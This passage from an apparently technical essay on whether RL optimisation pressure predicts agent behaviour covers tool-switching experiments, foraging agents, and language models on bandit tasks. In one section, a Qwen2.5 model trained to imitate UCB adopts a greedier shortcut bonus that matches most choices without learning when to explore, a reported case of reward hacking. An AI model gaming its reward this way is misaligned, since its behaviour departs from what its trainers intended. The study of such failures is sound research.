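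Those 90 runs are strong evidence against optimisation dominance at that amount of training. The network's design can't explain the result, because networks of the same design learned to switch after different pretraining.

The team tested nine rules, each with its own obstacle and usual tool. Of 210 runs, 138 learned to switch tools for none of the rules, 53 for all nine, and only 19 for some but not all. An average over all runs would therefore describe hardly any of them, which is the problem Orzack and Sober's check on individuals is meant to catch. In one run, the model never tried the alternative tool for one rule during training, yet its probability of switching on that rule rose by 93 percentage points. It had apparently learned a general habit of trying the other tool after a failure.

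### Counting successful groups

Whether the model learned to switch in a given run depended on how many groups of attempts contained a success with the new action. Under GRPO, a group in which every attempt fails provides no learning signal. One success in a group pushes the model towards switching, and a second adds little.

Let qᵢ be the probability that one attempt by the starting model at problem i switches at the right time and wins. If each group has N attempts and each problem appears r times, the expected number of successful groups is

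$$M = \sum_i r\left[1-(1-q_i)^N\right]$$

Researchers can calculate M before reinforcement learning begins. The team fitted a curve to the results of 400 runs:

$$P(\text{learns to switch}) = 1 - \exp\!\left(-e^{-5.75 + 3.47\log_{10} M}\right)$$

A run has a 10% chance of learning to switch when the expected number of successful groups is about 10, a 50% chance when it is about 35, and a 90% chance when it is about 80.

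The chance of learning depends on group size as well as the number of attempts. Suppose a run has 102,400 attempts, the rule has changed in 5% of problems, and an attempt at one of those problems has a 2% chance of switching and winning. With groups of 4, the run covers 25,600 problems, of which 1,280 have a changed rule. Each of those 1,280 groups has a 7.8% chance of containing a success, so M is about 99, and the curve gives a 96% chance of learning. With groups of 256, the run covers 400 problems, of which 20 have a changed rule. Nearly all of those 20 groups contain a success, so M is about 20, and the chance of learning is about 25%. In the team's runs with the most frequent switch, 9 of 10 learned with groups of 4 and 1 of 10 learned with groups of 256.

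More training could make up for a behaviour being rare at the start. At the 1-in-232 level, where no run had learned to switch, the team gave 20 new runs four or eight times the original budget. Fifteen learned, compared with the 15.1 predicted by a fitted curve. This match is weaker evidence for the curve than it seems, because the 400 runs used to fit it appear to include these 20. The finding that more training made the behaviour learnable does not depend on the curve.

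This result partly restores the case that optimisation pressure dominates. But as in Geodesic's toy model of cheating, the amount of training needed depends heavily on the starting model. For a switch ten times rarer still, the curve implies that a run would need about 40 times the original budget for even odds. Close to the threshold, two runs with the same settings can end with opposite behaviour by chance.

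The threshold of 35 is specific to this game and training method. The team changed the method in twelve ways and found that the count of groups always predicted learning better than a count of attempts or problems. But a lower learning rate doubled or tripled the number of groups needed, and a strong KL penalty raised it by about half. When the team fitted a curve without the runs that used lower learning rates or new model sizes, it did not predict those runs well.

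All the models trained with reinforcement learning were small, with at most 85 million parameters. The team also tried the game on OLMo 3 7B. Its final version won only 60% of ordinary games, mostly because it gave invalid replies, so the team could not run the training experiment on it.

### Artificial foragers

In *Adaptive patch foraging in deep reinforcement learning agents*, Wispinski, Butcher and colleagues (2022) gave artificial agents the same problem that ecologists give to birds. They trained 12 agents in a simulated 3D world with two patches. The reward for being in a patch fell by about 1% with each step, and a patch refilled when the agent entered the other one. They tested each agent with the patches 6, 8, 10 and 12 metres apart.

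The agents stayed longer when the patches were further apart, as the marginal value theorem predicts. But they stayed too long by an average of 15.8 steps (standard error 2.7). Nonacs found the same bias in most animals.

The theorem may be the wrong standard for these agents. It gives the stay that maximises average reward per step, but their training discounted future reward, so later reward counted for less. Discounting favours longer stays because the reward from a fresh patch comes only after a journey. In a simplified version of the task with a journey of 58 steps, close to the agents' average, the best stay is about 91 steps without discounting and about 118 if reward loses 1% of its value with each step of delay.

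Wispinski and colleagues used simulation to calculate the optimal time to leave a patch when future rewards are discounted. At each point in a patch, they compared the discounted reward from leaving immediately with the discounted reward from staying one more step, looking 5,000 steps ahead. On average, the agents stayed 0.9 steps longer than was optimal, with a standard error of 2.8, so the difference could easily be due to chance.

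A consistent bias thus became a near-perfect match on average, but only because errors at different distances cancelled out. The agents still stayed too long when the patches were 6 or 8 metres apart and left too early at 12 metres, so they adjusted to distance less than they should have. This systematic error means that discounting does not fully explain their behaviour.

Independent evidence supports discounting as part of the explanation for overstaying. The team trained agents with four discount settings, and those that discounted the future less came closer to the optimum given by the marginal value theorem, as expected if discounting causes overstaying.

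The reward lost by overstaying was probably small. In the simplified task, staying for the agents' average of 122 steps instead of 91 lowers the rate of reward by about 2%. That overstay of about 30 steps is larger than the 15.8 steps the team measured, probably because they calculated the theorem's leaving time from each agent's own average reward. An inefficient agent has a lower average, and a patch takes longer to decline to it, so this method gives a later leaving time, closer to the agent's own.

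The learning algorithm can matter as much as the discount. *World Models Unlock Optimal Foraging Strategies in Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Fonseca, Ríos and colleagues, 2025) compares three algorithms trained on the same foraging reward. DreamerV2, which learns to predict its surroundings and trains partly on imagined futures, stayed in patches for roughly the optimal time given by the theorem, though usually slightly longer. PPO, which learns by trial and error without such predictions, stayed much too long. R2D2 showed no sign of learning the task.

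Discounting can't explain PPO's behaviour well. The journeys took only 3 to 9 steps, so even a discount of 1% per step would raise the best stay for the longest journey only from about 40 steps to about 43. PPO also stayed longest when the patches were closest together, which is when the best stay is shortest under either standard.

Fonseca and colleagues attribute DreamerV2's success to its ability to predict. That is plausible, but the algorithms differed in many other ways, and the team did not tune the settings of any of them. The safer conclusion is that knowing the reward was not enough to predict how long these agents would stay.

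### Bandit tasks

In a multi-armed bandit task, an agent repeatedly chooses between options, called arms, whose average rewards it does not know. It has to balance trying unfamiliar arms against using the best one it has found. Researchers often measure its regret, which is the total expected reward it loses by not always choosing the best arm.

Some of the best evidence for optimisation dominance comes from tasks whose best solutions are known. In *Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents*, Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues (2020) trained networks with memory on ten prediction tasks and four two-armed bandit tasks of this kind. They trained ten networks on each task, starting from different random weights. The trained networks behaved almost exactly like the best solutions, and networks trained on the same task converged on the same behaviour.

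The match is most convincing for the prediction tasks, where only one set of predictions is best. In the bandit tasks several policies tie for best, so Mikulik and colleagues compared only how much reward the networks and an optimal policy earned. This avoids penalising a network for choosing a different optimal policy, but it hides any differences between those policies. The tasks lasted only 20 steps, and the networks had no pretraining for the reward to override. Mikulik and colleagues limit their conclusion to cases where the network can represent the best policy and training converges to it.

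Language models already have tendencies in bandit tasks before they are trained on them. Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Greedy Agents*, tested Google's Gemma 2 models on tasks with ten arms and 50 choices. Without such training, the 9- and 27-billion-parameter models tried only about 65% of the arms on average and mostly stuck with the best one they had found.

The team compared the models with a standard algorithm called UCB, short for upper confidence bound. At step t, UCB chooses the arm a with the highest value of

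$$Q(a) + c\sqrt{\frac{\log t}{n(a)}}$$

where Q(a) is the arm's average payout so far, n(a) is how often the agent has chosen it, and c is a constant. The second term is a bonus for uncertainty. It grows while the agent neglects an arm, so UCB never abandons one permanently.

When Schmied and colleagues asked the largest model to use UCB, it correctly worked out which arm to choose in 87% of cases. In those cases, it chose that arm only 21% of the time, and 58% of the time it chose the arm with the highest value among those it had already tried. Its choices were therefore much greedier than the ones it had calculated.

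Reinforcement learning on the payouts lowered regret in the models with 2 and 9 billion parameters. The smaller model's coverage of the arms fell at first, then ended about 12 percentage points above where it started, but the model still explored too little. With a bonus reward for trying new arms, coverage rose from 50% to 70% and regret fell further. A limit in the network probably doesn't explain the original shortfall, because supervised fine-tuning on UCB's choices brought the same model's regret to about UCB's level.

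In *When Greedy Wins*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025) looked more closely at what such training changes. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on tasks with five arms and 50 choices, then tested it over 300 choices. One version received the payouts as its reward, and another received a reward of 1 whenever it made the same choice as UCB. The table compares these versions with UCB, with a greedy rule that always picks the best arm so far, and with Thompson sampling, which draws at random from its beliefs about each arm to make a choice.

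| Policy | Average reward | Chose the best arm | Never chose the best arm from step 150 on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 before training | 0.79 | 63% | 0% of episodes |
| Trained on payouts | 1.01 | 80% | 4.7% |
| Trained to match UCB | 1.05 | 86% | 9.4% |
| UCB | 1.04 | 81% | 4.7% |
| Thompson sampling | 1.00 | 79% | 0% |
| Greedy rule | 1.01 | 72% | 25% |

The greedy rule, Thompson sampling and the model trained on payouts earned almost the same average reward, so the optimality gap alone could not distinguish them. But the greedy rule abandoned the best arm in a quarter of episodes, while Thompson sampling never did. The comparison between the trained models and UCB is less certain because each had only 64 test episodes, so rates of 9.4% and 4.7% correspond to six episodes and three.

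The model trained to match UCB also learned a slightly different rule. In its reasoning, it usually replaced the bonus with one that depends only on how often it has chosen the arm:

$$Q(a) + c\sqrt{\frac{\log(n(a)+1)}{n(a)}}$$

When c is 0.5, an arm the agent has tried once gets a bonus of 0.42 under both rules at step 2. By step 300, UCB's bonus for that arm has grown to 1.19, while the learned rule's is still 0.42. A bad first result can therefore lead the model to never choose that arm again.

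Chen and colleagues think the reward encouraged this shortcut. Late in an episode, UCB usually chooses the arm with the best average, so a model can match most of UCB's choices without learning when UCB explores. The errors are consistently greedy choices, even though the best policy for this reward would copy UCB exactly.

A model's associations with words can also affect its choices. In *Semantic Bandits*, Austin, Suleman and Cheung (2026) gave language models three-armed bandit tasks and changed only the arms' names. They scored regret from 0, for always choosing the best arm, to 1, for always choosing the worst. In a clothing recommendation task, Qwen3-32B scored 0.16 when the names were random strings, close to UCB's 0.15. It scored 0.01 when the best arm was named "Highest", and 0.90 when the worst arm was. In most conditions, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite was much less sensitive to names than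 the other two models they tested.

*Failing to Explore* (2026) describes a similar weakness in search tasks, where language models often settled near the first good solution they found and did worse than simple search rules. Neither study trained its models on the task, so the results describe models that training could start from, not the effect of optimisation pressure. An experimenter could extend the *Semantic Bandits* design by applying the same reinforcement learning under helpful and misleading names, then checking whether the difference between the two conditions disappears.

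### Which optimum to compare with

These studies used several standards of comparison, and a model can match one but not another. The choice of standard also determines what a match would show.

| Standard | Information needed to calculate it | What a match would support |
|---|---|---|
| Best possible policy for the stated reward | The task and the reward | Optimisation dominance in the strict sense |
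| Best policy with discounting | Also the discount used in training | The reward and discount predict behaviour without the starting model |
| Best policy with a KL penalty | Also the starting model | Training reached its objective, but the starting model still matters |
| Best policy the network can represent | Also the network's limits | The reward determines behaviour within those limits |

The best policy under a KL penalty depends on the starting model, so a comparison against that policy already uses what Orzack and Sober call an uncensored model.

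*A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* uses the strictest standard, the highest reward that any policy could earn, whether or not the network can represent that policy. If J\* is that reward, J_net the most the network could earn and J the reward of the trained policy, the gap has two parts:

$$J^* - J = (J^* - J_{\mathrm{net}}) + (J_{\mathrm{net}} - J)$$

Dymetman calls the shortfall caused by the network's limits a misspecification gap and the shortfall caused by training an optimisation gap. Suppose the best possible policy wins 100% of games, the best policy the network can represent wins 90%, and the trained policy wins 85%. The misspecification gap is then 10 points and the optimisation gap is 5.

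Dymetman's three-symbol example shows that the second kind can occur without the first. When he let the model take both earlier symbols into account, it could represent the best policy exactly, but training under a weak KL penalty still collapsed towards a single sequence. Starting from a model already trained under a moderate penalty greatly reduced the collapse, so the starting point affected the result even though the objective was the same.

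J_net is hard to measure directly, but an experimenter can often put a lower limit on it by training the same network to imitate the best policy. If imitation succeeds, as it did when the smallest Gemma model imitated UCB, the network can represent behaviour at least that good. Failure doesn't show that the network can't, because the imitation training might have been poor.

A respected algorithm may not be optimal for a given task. Schmied and colleagues treat UCB as the upper limit on performance, yet with 20 arms and 50 choices the two larger Gemma models had lower regret than UCB. They attribute this to the short test. UCB tries every arm once before comparing them, which uses 20 of the 50 choices. Those 20 choices would be a negligible share of a test with thousands, so the best policy depends on how long the task lasts.

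The standard can also leave out information that the agent has. UCB ignores the names of the arms, but in ordinary life something called "Highest" probably is the highest, so trying that arm first is reasonable. Continuing to choose it without checking the others is more clearly an error.

### Fixing the choice beforehand

A researcher who chooses among these standards after seeing the results can make the claim of dominance hard to refute. Pierce and Ollason raised this objection to optimal foraging theory.

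The risk of a false match grows quickly with the number of standards. Suppose a wrong theory has a 10% chance of matching the data by luck under any one standard. If the results under five standards are independent, the chance of at least one match is 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41%. In practice the standards overlap, so the chance would usually be lower, but still above 10%.

A researcher who has not committed to a standard can also call the same policy either a poor optimiser or an excellent one. Chen and colleagues' imitator, for example, fell short of its stated reward because it did not always match UCB, but it earned slightly more from the arms than UCB did.

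The discounted optimum in Wispinski and colleagues' study is more defensible than this. Discounting was already part of the agents' training, and the team used simulations of the theorem to help choose the four settings. They did not adjust the discount afterwards to fit the agents' behaviour. A separate prediction for each distance would have made a stronger main test, because errors in opposite directions could not have cancelled out.

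An experimenter can prevent this problem by publishing the standard before training begins. For a foraging agent, the standard would state the reward, the discount, any KL penalty and the expected length of stay at each distance. It would also state how large an error counts as a failure, both in behaviour and in reward. Both thresholds are needed because, in the three-attempt puzzle, a player that never switches would have passed with a 2% tolerance in reward.

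The experimenter should also vary the proposed cause of any departure from the stated reward. If discounting explains overstaying, agents trained with different discounts should differ by the predicted number of steps. If the network is too small, a larger one should come closer to the optimum under the same training.

Researchers who propose a new constraint or standard after a failed test should try it on fresh runs and keep the original failure on record.
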